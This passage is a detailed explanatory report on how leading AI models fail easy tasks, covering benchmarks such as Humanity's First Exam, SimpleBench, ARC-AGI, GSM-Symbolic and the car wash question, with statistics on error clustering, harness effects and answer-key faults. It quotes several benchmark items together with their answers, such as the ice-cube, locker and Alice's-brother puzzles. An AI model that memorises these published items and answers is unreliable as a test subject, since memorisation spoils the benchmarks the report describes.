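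It would then pass 70% of families and fail 30%. In fact it failed only 7.6%, so its errors must be bunched together.

This conclusion depends on the 16-answer rule. With only four answers per family, independent errors would give $0.978^4$, or 91.5%, close to the actual 92.4%, so the errors would look scattered.

Astra gave 3,264 answers, six for each of 544 prompts, and about 72 of them were wrong. Its strict score fell short of 100% by the equivalent of 10.3 families. If the exam uses the counting formula, each family with an error lowers the score by the equivalent of between two-thirds of a family and a whole one, so the errors must lie in 11 to 15 families. That leaves at least 121 families in which all 24 of Astra's answers were correct. If its errors had been independent, only about 80 families would have been free of them.

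The other leading models show the same pattern. If errors were independent, accuracies of 96% to 98% would give scores between 52% and 72%, but the five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

Bunched errors could still follow several patterns, some of which would give nearly the same score. The table compares Astra with four invented models, each 97.8% accurate.

| Pattern of errors | Family pass^4 |
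|---|---|
| Every answer has a 2.2% chance of being wrong | 70% |
| 12 prompts always wrong, each in a different family | 91.2% |
| 24 prompts wrong half the time, two in each of 12 families | 91.2% |
| 12 prompts always wrong, filling three families | 97.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |

The two patterns at 91.2% would affect a user differently. If a model always misses a prompt, asking again produces another wrong answer, but if it misses half the time, a second attempt often gives a different answer, so the user at least has a sign that something is wrong. Google DeepMind could distinguish these cases by publishing the number of correct answers for each prompt, without revealing the private questions.

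### Pictures and extra reasoning

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to errors in visual perception. Rojas reports that mistakes about position, direction or the course of a path made up 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects another 23%, which leaves 19% for other visual mistakes.

The 73% share of visual errors is partly due to the exam's composition, since 58% of the prompts include a picture. Dividing each share of the errors by the number of prompts of that type gives a fairer comparison. If all the non-visual errors came from text-only prompts, prompts with pictures went wrong about twice as often as the rest. If some of those errors came from picture prompts, the ratio is higher. Text-only questions therefore still produce a substantial number of failures, though a reader who saw only the 73% might think models hardly fail on them any more.

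Many models can use more computing time for intermediate reasoning before they answer. Kelly and colleagues found that this helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. Techkoll summarizes the finding more strongly, reporting that more computing time does not solve the problem, although Kelly and colleagues did find a smaller gain. Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that scores shift with the amount of computing effort used for each answer, so the ranking of models may change when developers adjust them. A buyer who plans to use a cheaper, faster setting cannot assume that a score from a more expensive one will apply.

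### What the pattern means for users

The bunching makes no difference to someone who asks many unrelated elementary questions, because their results depend only on average accuracy. A model with Astra's accuracy would answer ten such questions all correctly about 80% of the time, if they were as hard for models as the exam's questions.

Because the errors are bunched, the overall error rate of 2.2% is a poor guide for someone with one recurring task, such as counting the boxes in photographs of a warehouse shelf. In the 11 to 15 families where Astra made mistakes, between 20% and 27% of its answers were wrong, and in all the others it made none. A recurring task is likely to belong to a family without errors, where the model may work well for a long time. If it belongs to one of the others, one in every four or five answers could be wrong.

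Such a user can learn a lot from a trial on their own task because errors are not scattered evenly. The trial has to be long enough to reveal the errors. If a fifth of the answers are wrong and the errors are independent, four attempts will all succeed 41% of the time, and the user will wrongly conclude that the task is safe. Twelve attempts will all succeed only 7% of the time. The attempts should also use different photographs and wordings.

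A trial without errors doesn't rule out rare failures. If a warehouse needs fewer than one wrong count in a thousand, the rule of three implies that it would have to test the model on about 3,000 varied photographs without finding an error. Otherwise, it would have to keep a person checking the counts.

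## Other tests of easy tasks and how quickly models improved on them

Humanity's First Exam has only one round of scores so far, but older tests of easy tasks have a longer record. People beat the best models on each of these older tests at launch. Their lead lasted about two years on a set of trick questions and six months on a set of small video games. On some visual tasks, people were still far ahead in July 2026.

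### Trick questions and assistant tasks

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording that require no more than high-school knowledge. In one published question, Beth puts four ice cubes into a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She averages five cubes a minute while frying a crispy egg. Solvers must work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute. The answer is zero because ice melts in a hot pan, but the six options also include 20, the total number of cubes Beth used, and 11, the number she added in the third minute.

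In autumn 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on these questions, while nine people averaged 83.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in November 2025. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% in September 2026. The test's makers used to say on their page that everyday human reasoning "still surpasses" the leading models, but they have now struck out those words.

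A three-point lead over nine people shows that models have caught up with people on such questions, but it is too small to show that models are better. Fable 5.1 still got more than one in eight answers wrong. People got about one in six wrong, so some of the questions are not easy in the strict sense that nearly everybody gets them right.

GAIA tests AI assistants on questions that often require tools such as a web browser. Its creators called the questions "conceptually simple for humans yet challenging for most advanced AIs". According to Margondai and colleagues, when GAIA was released in 2023, people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins (add-ons that connect it to other software) answered 15%. They add that agent frameworks, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps, have since raised scores substantially. These scores measure a model and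 its tools together, so a better browser can raise them even if the model hasn't changed.

### From coloured grids to video games

The ARC-AGI series has the longest record. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, the first set of coloured-grid puzzles, in 2019. In one puzzle, irregular green lines run across a black grid, and the hidden rule is that every black area completely enclosed by the lines turns yellow.

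ARC-AGI-1 remained hard for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, and the best contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5%. In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 53.0%. People also found some of the puzzles hard. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which crowd-workers averaged 64% on a public set.

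ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles with more complicated rules. At first o3 scored 3.0% on it, and the organisers consider scores below 5% noise. By December 2025, the startup Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That is higher than the average person's score of 66% in the organisers' own tests. *AI benchmarks*, from the site There's AI For That, lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in April 2026.

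ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes one game as similar to a maze with guards and moving patrols, where the player has to find out by trial what each coloured shape does.

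The score depends on whether the model finishes and how many actions it takes. A model that takes $a$ actions on a level where the human baseline is $h$ gets a credit of $(h/a)^2$, with a cap slightly above the human pace. A model that takes 100 actions where people take 10 therefore gets 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one-fifteenth of the total, so a model that completes only that level at the human pace scores 6.7% for the game. The organisers stop a run when the model has used five times as many actions as the human baseline, and a model that finishes only the first level just before that point scores 0.27%.

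The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Under this formula, it could have completed hardly any levels, or completed the first one or two in many games very slowly. A score of 100% means that a model completed every level and overall needed no more actions than the human baseline.

That baseline is demanding. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered including it if at least two people finished, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The number of actions for each level comes from the middle of the range among people who completed it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people collectively, but someone who gave up halfway through a game would score well below 100%.

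### One model, two scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also depend on the harness, the program that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. In the official harness, the only thing a model keeps from one move to the next is the notes it chooses to write down. OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this handicapped its models. It changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. No leading model had got past the first level of one game with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

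ARC Prize now reports results for both kinds of harness.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figure comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. Much of the press coverage in September compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the two models used different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large gain.

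GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In the standard harness at maximum effort, it scored 34 points lower and cost more to run. Its low scores in the standard harness were therefore mostly due to limits on what information it could keep between moves. In the adapted harness at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

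ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it wants to treat all companies' models alike and thinks that a future general AI should manage without special help. The adapted harness shows how well the model can perform for customers who use the features that OpenAI provides. The 30-point gap matters to anyone who needs a reliable system, because an application that discards GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning after each step may perform much worse than the headline score suggests.

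### Pictures that need more than one look

People still did far better than models on questions about pictures in the summer of 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presented ActiveVision, a benchmark of 85 questions in 17 kinds of task. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per question. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved nine questions (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved three. GPT-5.5 solved two questions when given the text without the picture.

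One kind of task shows a tangled rope with labelled points along it. The solver starts at a green "S", follows the rope to its other end, and lists the labels in order. The three people got all five of these questions right, and none of the models solved any. On this and two similar kinds of task, the models usually went wrong in the first or second step.

A person following the rope looks at one stretch, guesses where it continues, and looks again to check. Zhang and colleagues call this active observation. A model converts the whole picture into a fixed sequence of numerical codes once, before it starts to reason. It could still return to different parts of that sequence as it reasons, so this design doesn't by itself rule out active observation. To test whether models do this, the researchers made pictures that nobody can describe briefly. For example, twenty dots scattered at random have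 190 distances between pairs. A solver that describes such a picture to itself once and then works from the description loses the details it needs to answer.

The errors fit this account. Models counting objects missed a larger share of them in more crowded pictures. When asked to find differences between two panels, models tended to report none. GPT-5.5 missed every real difference at its three highest effort settings and never reported one that wasn't there. Extra reasoning helped little. Going from no reasoning to the highest setting raised GPT-5.5's score from 2.4% to 10.6% but multiplied the cost per question nearly a hundredfold.

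Tools helped much more. When Fable 5 could write and run its own image-processing programs, its score rose from 3.5% to 50.6%, although each question took about 14 minutes and cost $7.63. The programs often failed on realistic textures, and the models did not detect these failures. On one maze, a program labeled a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a route through it. The model accepted the route, although a person looking at the drawing would have seen the mistake at once.

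ActiveVision is too small to rank the models. The researchers designed every task to exploit one suspected weakness, so a score of 10.6% does not mean that models fail nine out of ten ordinary questions about pictures. The pictures are also artificial, since a program drew the shapes and an image generator made them look like photographs. The leading models of November 2026 did far better on Humanity's First Exam, which has many simple pictures, but most of the errors there were visual too. The weakness therefore seems to have become smaller or rarer on simple pictures without going away.

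### Failures collected by students

For *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026), students on a graduate AI course in Lausanne each proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots had failed in October 2025. After cleaning, 235 questions remained: 108 with text only, 43 about a picture, and 84 that require the model to produce a picture. A typical text question is what shape a square would be if every square were a circle and every circle were a triangle.

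The students judged which questions were easy, and the benchmark has no human baseline. Some of the tasks, such as working out a two-step cipher from a handful of coded words, would take most people much longer than a few seconds. The benchmark is therefore less clearly a test of easy tasks than Humanity's First Exam is.

The benchmark is still useful for tracking progress because Santelmo and colleagues tested several generations of models on the same questions, with four attempts at each text or picture question.

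| Model | Text only | Questions about a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.6% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 58.7% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered most of the text questions correctly, even though both were already available when the students collected the chatbot failures. The students may have used other models or settings, but some probably saw a chatbot fail once on a question it usually gets right.

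Newer models still get some questions wrong on every attempt. GPT-5.5 missed 10.2% of the text questions in all four attempts. Since its average error rate was 16%, nearly two-thirds of its wrong answers came from questions it never got right. Models had particular trouble counting objects in pictures, and none scored above about 57%. Image-generating models did even worse, and the best of them satisfied 54.8% of the requests.

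Giving models a tool for running code did not always help with the text questions. It raised the score of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap and fast model, by nine points but lowered GPT-5.4's by five. The models often wrote a correct program but miscopied the text into it.

### General progress or a series of repairs

Models may be getting better at reasoning and perception in general, and so improving on easy tasks along with hard ones. Or developers may be training away each published weakness while people keep finding new ones. If progress is general, the next model will probably do better on a user's elementary task that has never appeared in a benchmark, but it may not if developers are only fixing known weaknesses.

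The clearest sign of targeted training appeared when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was solving a coloured grid and referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6 in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use these numbers for those colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colour code. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that the model's training included a good deal of ARC data. It also describes how a developer could go further by having a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, checking the solutions with a program, and training the model on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

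Contest entries show that a system can do well on these puzzles without being good at much else. The 2025 winners scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 with a very small model they had trained on artificial puzzles. In May of that year, o3, a far more capable general model, had scored 3%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in this year's contest, with the best entry reaching 91.25%.

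This evidence shows that targeted training can raise a score, but not how much of any particular model's score comes from that training. Gemini's familiarity with the colour code proves that it had seen such puzzles, but it may also have become better at reasoning.

A sharp drop on a new test is also ambiguous. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 0.4% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The drop may mean that its success on the grids did not come from a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, since one would expect some of that ability to carry over to the games. It may also reflect the exploration and memory that the games require, and the later results from OpenAI's models suggest that the standard harness caused part of the gap.

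Blind-Spots-Bench offers better evidence of general progress. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 came out before the benchmark was published in July 2026, so their developers could not have trained them on the published test. They still did much better on it than their predecessors. Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten well-known text benchmarks, also tended to do better on the students' questions.

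Part of these gains may come from how the students chose the questions. They mainly targeted two chatbots and kept the questions those chatbots got wrong, which lowers those two chatbots' scores in particular. A newer model that makes different mistakes would score higher on the collection even if it made as many mistakes overall. SimpleBench has the same problem because its makers wanted questions that challenged the models of the time, as Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes.

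The Chinese model GLM-4.7 scored 61.3% on the text questions, and its successor GLM-5.2 scored 73.8%. The students had collected their questions before GLM-4.7 came out, so they cannot have produced this gain by choosing questions that GLM-4.7 failed. With 108 questions, the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

The same benchmark also gives some support to the view that targeted training raised scores. Models with published weights, such as GLM, tended to score lower on the students' questions than closed models with a similar Intelligence Index. Santelmo and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that developers had tuned the open-weight models for widely used benchmarks. The most likely explanation for the results on the text questions is that models have improved in general and that targeted training has raised some scores further.

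A stronger test would compare several generations of models on two similar sets of easy questions, one public and one secret. If developers were mainly training on published questions, scores on the public set would rise faster than scores on the secret set. Google DeepMind could make this comparison with the public and private prompts of Humanity's First Exam once newer models have taken it, provided the two sets started out equally hard.

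Even equal gains on both sets could come from repairs to known faults, since developers who know that models miscount mugs can train them on other counting questions without seeing the private ones. Testers would also need to measure how hard it is to find new kinds of failure. They could write, say, 1,000 elementary questions for each new generation of models without trying them on any model first, and report how many each model gets wrong. If that number fell between generations on kinds of task that nobody had publicised, repairs to known faults could not explain the fall. Benchmarks built from known failures cannot provide this figure, because their designers discard the questions that models get right.

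## Experiments that reword or alter a question

A model that gets an easy question wrong may lack the necessary skill, or it may have the skill but fail to use it on a question in that form. To find out which, researchers change something that should not matter (names, numbers, wording or an irrelevant detail) while keeping the required skill the same. They then compare the model's success rates on the original and altered versions. A lower rate on the altered version shows that the model's success depended on the surface form of the question, but only if the altered version is as easy and as clear as the original and the drop is larger than chance would produce. Critics have challenged these experiments on both points.

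### New names and numbers

The best-known experiment of this kind used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems that the best models had nearly mastered by 2024. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, which they gave to 25 models. In another version, they added to each problem a sentence that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

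| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the problems lowered the scores of the small models (Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Google's Gemma 2 9B) by several points but barely changed GPT-4o's score. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen the original problems in training, which would have inflated their scores on those problems.

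Many of these drops could also be due to chance. A model with a true accuracy of 85% will usually score somewhere between 78% and 92% on a test of 100 questions, and each model had only one score on the originals. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact in their significance test. They now accept that their results are not statistically significant if the test allows for error in both scores.

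They had also pointed to the variation in scores across the 50 tests, on which Gemma's best score was more than 12 points above its worst. But if a model had a 79.1% chance of solving each question, chance alone would give its scores a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and Gemma's was only 3.0.

Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this is the wrong comparison, because somebody who understands a problem should solve it whatever names it uses, so scores should hardly vary. Gemma sometimes solved a problem but failed a version with different names. That is good evidence of brittleness on individual problems, but it doesn't show that average accuracy falls when the names and numbers change.

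The new numbers also made the problems slightly harder, because more of the answers had three digits. Gemma got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. On problems with four calculations, that difference alone would lower accuracy by about two percentage points.

### One irrelevant sentence

Chance cannot explain the much larger drops in the last column. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant detail, generally did not help.

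The sentence added to the kiwi problem is clearly irrelevant, but some of the other added sentences are less clearly so. One problem gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about the food that is left. Pupils also learn to expect every number in a word problem to matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so it is not known how much of GPT-4o's 32-point drop was due to unclear questions.

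The strongest model in the experiment, o1-preview, lost about half as much accuracy as GPT-4o. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* retested the claims on 2026 frontier models to correct the record, because the 2024 paper was still widely cited and no follow-up had shown that its claims no longer held. In more recent experiments with other questions, described below, unstated or misleading details still caused errors in 2026.

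### Alice's brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, avoided small samples by asking very few questions many times. In their main problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters each of her brothers has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also their sister. They used four pairs of numbers and gave each model at least 30 attempts at each version under each set of instructions.

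GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Each version was tried 60 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Averaged over the versions, GPT-4o was right 65% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most other models scored below 20%. On the version with four sisters, the models' most common answer was four, so a majority vote over several attempts would also have been wrong.

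Control questions showed that the models had the necessary knowledge. Most were right nearly every time when asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the main problem, M + 1. The models could therefore include Alice when counting the girls, but often left her out when counting her brother's sisters.

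Alice's brother could have a different set of sisters if the children do not share both parents. To remove this kind of ambiguity, Nezhurina and colleagues wrote a version about friends, which specified that everyone mentioned was friends with everyone else and had no other friends. The models' success rate still varied strongly with the numbers in the problem. The researchers did not measure how many people solve the problem, though, and it resembles a riddle that a hurried reader could get wrong.

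Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released shortly after the first version of the paper, solved three of the four original versions every time. It did much worse on a related problem that had not yet been published. In that problem, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the model must say how many brothers Alice has. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's training data included the original problem, and they showed that such training can produce this kind of pattern. A small Llama model that they trained on examples of the original problem solved most versions of it but still did poorly on the one about Alice and Bob.

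OpenAI's o1-preview solved all these versions almost every time. Its results varied only on a longer problem about overlapping circles of colleagues, from below 60% to above 80% correct depending on a single number in the problem.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Models might also fail an easy question because it resembles a hard one they know. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* by editing a few words in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious.

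One of the original questions has 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes every third one (opening it if closed, closing it if open), and so on up to the hundredth person. How many lockers are open at the end? A locker changes once for each number that divides its position. Locker 12 changes six times (for 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12) and ends up closed, while locker 9 changes three times (for 1, 3 and 9) and ends up open. Only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the open lockers are 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100, ten in all.

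In the altered version, only the first two people walk down the row. The first opens all the lockers and the second closes half of them, leaving 50 open. Google's Gemini answered 10, the solution to the original puzzle.

All ten models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9%, and OpenAI's o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. These drops overstate the problem, because the people editing the puzzles had instructions to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer, and to edit the puzzle again if they didn't.

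Malek and colleagues then retold 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. All nine models in this comparison did better on the retold versions, GPT-4o by 19 percentage points and o3 by five. They conclude that the familiar wording caused part of the failure. Selection affects this comparison too. The original puzzles were chosen partly because models failed them, and Malek and colleagues kept a retold puzzle only if the model that had rewritten it could also solve it.

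The mistakes are better evidence of recall. Human annotators found that 38 of o1's 97 solutions contained material from the original puzzle. In 22 of them, o1 reproduced almost the whole original solution and got the answer wrong. A model that simply reasoned badly would rarely arrive at the old solution. A person who recognised a famous puzzle might also suspect a typing error in the altered version, but a helpful reply would then mention the difference. A later section discusses why a recalled pattern can override the text in front of the model.

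### Simple tasks made longer

Malek and colleagues also wrote programs that generate simple tasks of any length. In one task, the model must decide which of four assignments of true and false makes a logical formula true. As the formula's maximum depth of nesting rose from 4 to 12, o3's accuracy fell from 100% to 45%. Guessing would give 25%. In another task, the model must plan a trip within a budget. With ten cities on the map and five to visit, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found a valid route in at least one of five attempts on 90% of the tasks. With twenty cities and eight to visit, it did so on 5%.

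Malek and colleagues describe the longer tasks as tedious for people but no more difficult. But they didn't test people, and someone evaluating a deeply nested formula by hand would make mistakes too. These tasks also take far longer than the few seconds needed for a clearly easy task. The results show that models which reason at length still lose accuracy as the work gets longer, but the results are weak evidence about failures on easy questions. Malek and colleagues note that a similar study by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had further problems, because some of its puzzles had no solution and it may not have accounted for limits on the length of the models' answers.

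### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, social media users shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but chatbots often recommended walking. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took this as confirmation that AI is not so intelligent.

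That month, Wunderlich published a larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models. On a single try, 11 of the 53 models correctly said "drive". When each model answered ten times, five were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Another 15 were right some of the time, including GPT-5 with seven out of ten, and 33 were never right. Ten correct answers out of ten are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%, so even the best five may not be fully reliable on this question.

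Perplexity's Sonar correctly recommended driving, but for a reason unrelated to the car: walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten repeated runs, it gave the same reason but recommended walking every time.

Rapidata, a polling company, put the car wash question to 10,000 people as a choice between two buttons, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". Some of the others may have tapped without reading, but random tapping would account for all the wrong answers only if 57% of participants had done it. Many people probably misread the question or thought it asked whether such a short drive was worthwhile. The question is therefore not easy by the standard that nearly everybody should succeed, and GPT-5 did about as well as the average participant.

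The text around the question can matter more than the choice of model. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with each of several prompts. The model was never right without further instructions, but it was right 85% of the time when told to set out the situation, task, action and result first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave these instructions to the newer Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the same instructions were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, its success rate fell to 30% with one such prompt and to zero with another. A model's answer in a bare chat window is therefore weak evidence of how it will answer the same question inside a product.

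### When the right answer changes

A model might answer "drive" because it has inferred that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between these explanations by adding questions in which the car doesn't need to be there. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

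They first studied seven models with published weights, which allowed them to calculate the probability of each answer exactly. For a distance $d$, they measured the preference for walking as

$$s(d)=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive}),$$

and varied $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. If a model treated the presence of the car as a requirement, $s$ would stay below zero at every distance and would not depend on $d$. Instead, it fell with distance in much the same way as when the user was going to a coffee shop:

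$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a negative number, different for each model. The need for the car thus made driving somewhat more likely at all distances, without settling the matter. Six of the models preferred walking at 100 metres and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, gpt-oss-120b, recommended driving throughout, but only because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

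Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, with the questions in each pair differing by one or a few words. In one pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" reverses the right answer, because a person can carry a lamp. They kept a question only if at least four of five human raters agreed on the answer, which largely meets the objection that such questions are ambiguous. Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026. The main score, selectivity, is how often a model respects the hidden requirement when it applies, minus how often the model acts as if the requirement applied when it doesn't, so a model that always gives the cautious answer scores zero.

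| | Respects the requirement when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters. The raters' score is somewhat too high because questions were kept based on how much the same raters agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 would have come first on a test of only the questions where the requirement applies, but it came fourth on selectivity. The models did worst on questions like the car wash, where something has to be at the destination. Their answers met that requirement 73% of the time on average, compared with at least 92% for every other type. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models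 answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

These pairs also give reason to doubt prompts that seem to fix the problem. Li and colleagues gave four models three kinds of instruction, one of which was to list the conditions for reaching the goal. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction clearly improved selectivity, by four points on a scale of 100. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions made it more likely to apply requirements that were absent. Jo's successful prompts may have worked partly by making the model favour driving in general. Driving was always correct in that experiment, so its results can't show whether this happened.

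### From altered questions to ordinary use

Altered questions can show that a model has a skill but fails to use it when the wording changes. Researchers choose the alterations, often to make models fail, so the results don't measure how often users encounter these failures. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in designing questions to make models fail. Its 1,145 questions ask for help with something impossible, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and surround the impossible part with numbers meant to prompt a calculation. Other models rewrote the questions until they sounded natural and a strong model still failed them.

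Claude Opus 4.7, the best of twelve models, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the questions, and eight models did so in less than 30%. In 13.5% of its answers, Opus 4.7 failed even though it noticed the impossibility, because it went along with the request. When Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying fact in such cases without the misleading task, models could often supply it, just as earlier models could count the girls in Alice's family. But they caution that their benchmark exposes weaknesses and does not estimate how common such failures are in everyday use.

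Such an estimate would also need to include how often real questions have the feature that causes trouble. Suppose models missed an unstated need to bring something along 27% of the time, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues. If one in 500 requests for everyday advice depended on such a need, about one answer in 1,850 would be wrong for this reason. If one in 20 did, it would be one answer in 74. The experiments don't measure how common such requests are, and researchers could find out only by sampling what people ask. Ordinary paraphrases, such as those Faghih and colleagues used, are closer to real use than famous puzzles with a word changed, because users phrase the same request in many ways.

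## Wrong answer keys, selected questions and human error rates

A benchmark records a failure whenever a model's answer differs from the answer key, so a mistake in the key counts against the model. Faulty questions can hide the remaining real failures on an old, easy test that models have nearly mastered. On a new, hard test, such questions can make models look much weaker than they are.

### Real failures hidden by faulty questions

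Vendrow and colleagues checked a sample of 300 GSM8K problems by hand and found 26 too badly written to keep and one with the wrong answer. One discarded problem has ten stalls of cows at the start and twenty by the end. In SVAMP, a similar collection, the answer key gives 2 for a problem in which you had 14 bags of cookies and must work out how many bags of cookies you have.

About 9% of the GSM8K sample was therefore faulty, while leading models had error rates of about 5% on the test. These models must have agreed with the key on some of the faulty questions, and a model could score 100% only by reproducing the key's mistakes. This makes small differences in score hard to interpret. Suppose one model solves all 273 sound problems and agrees with the key on 13 of the 27 faulty ones, while another misses five sound problems but happens to agree with the key on 18 faulty ones. Both score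 286 out of 300, although only the second got any sound problems wrong.

Vendrow and colleagues call their cleaned tests *platinum* benchmarks, meaning that a perfect model could score 100% on them. To find faulty questions, they tested several leading models on every question and inspected the questions that at least one model got wrong. If a question was faulty, they corrected its answer or dropped it. This takes much less work than inspecting every question, but it misses any faulty question on which every model's answer matches the key.

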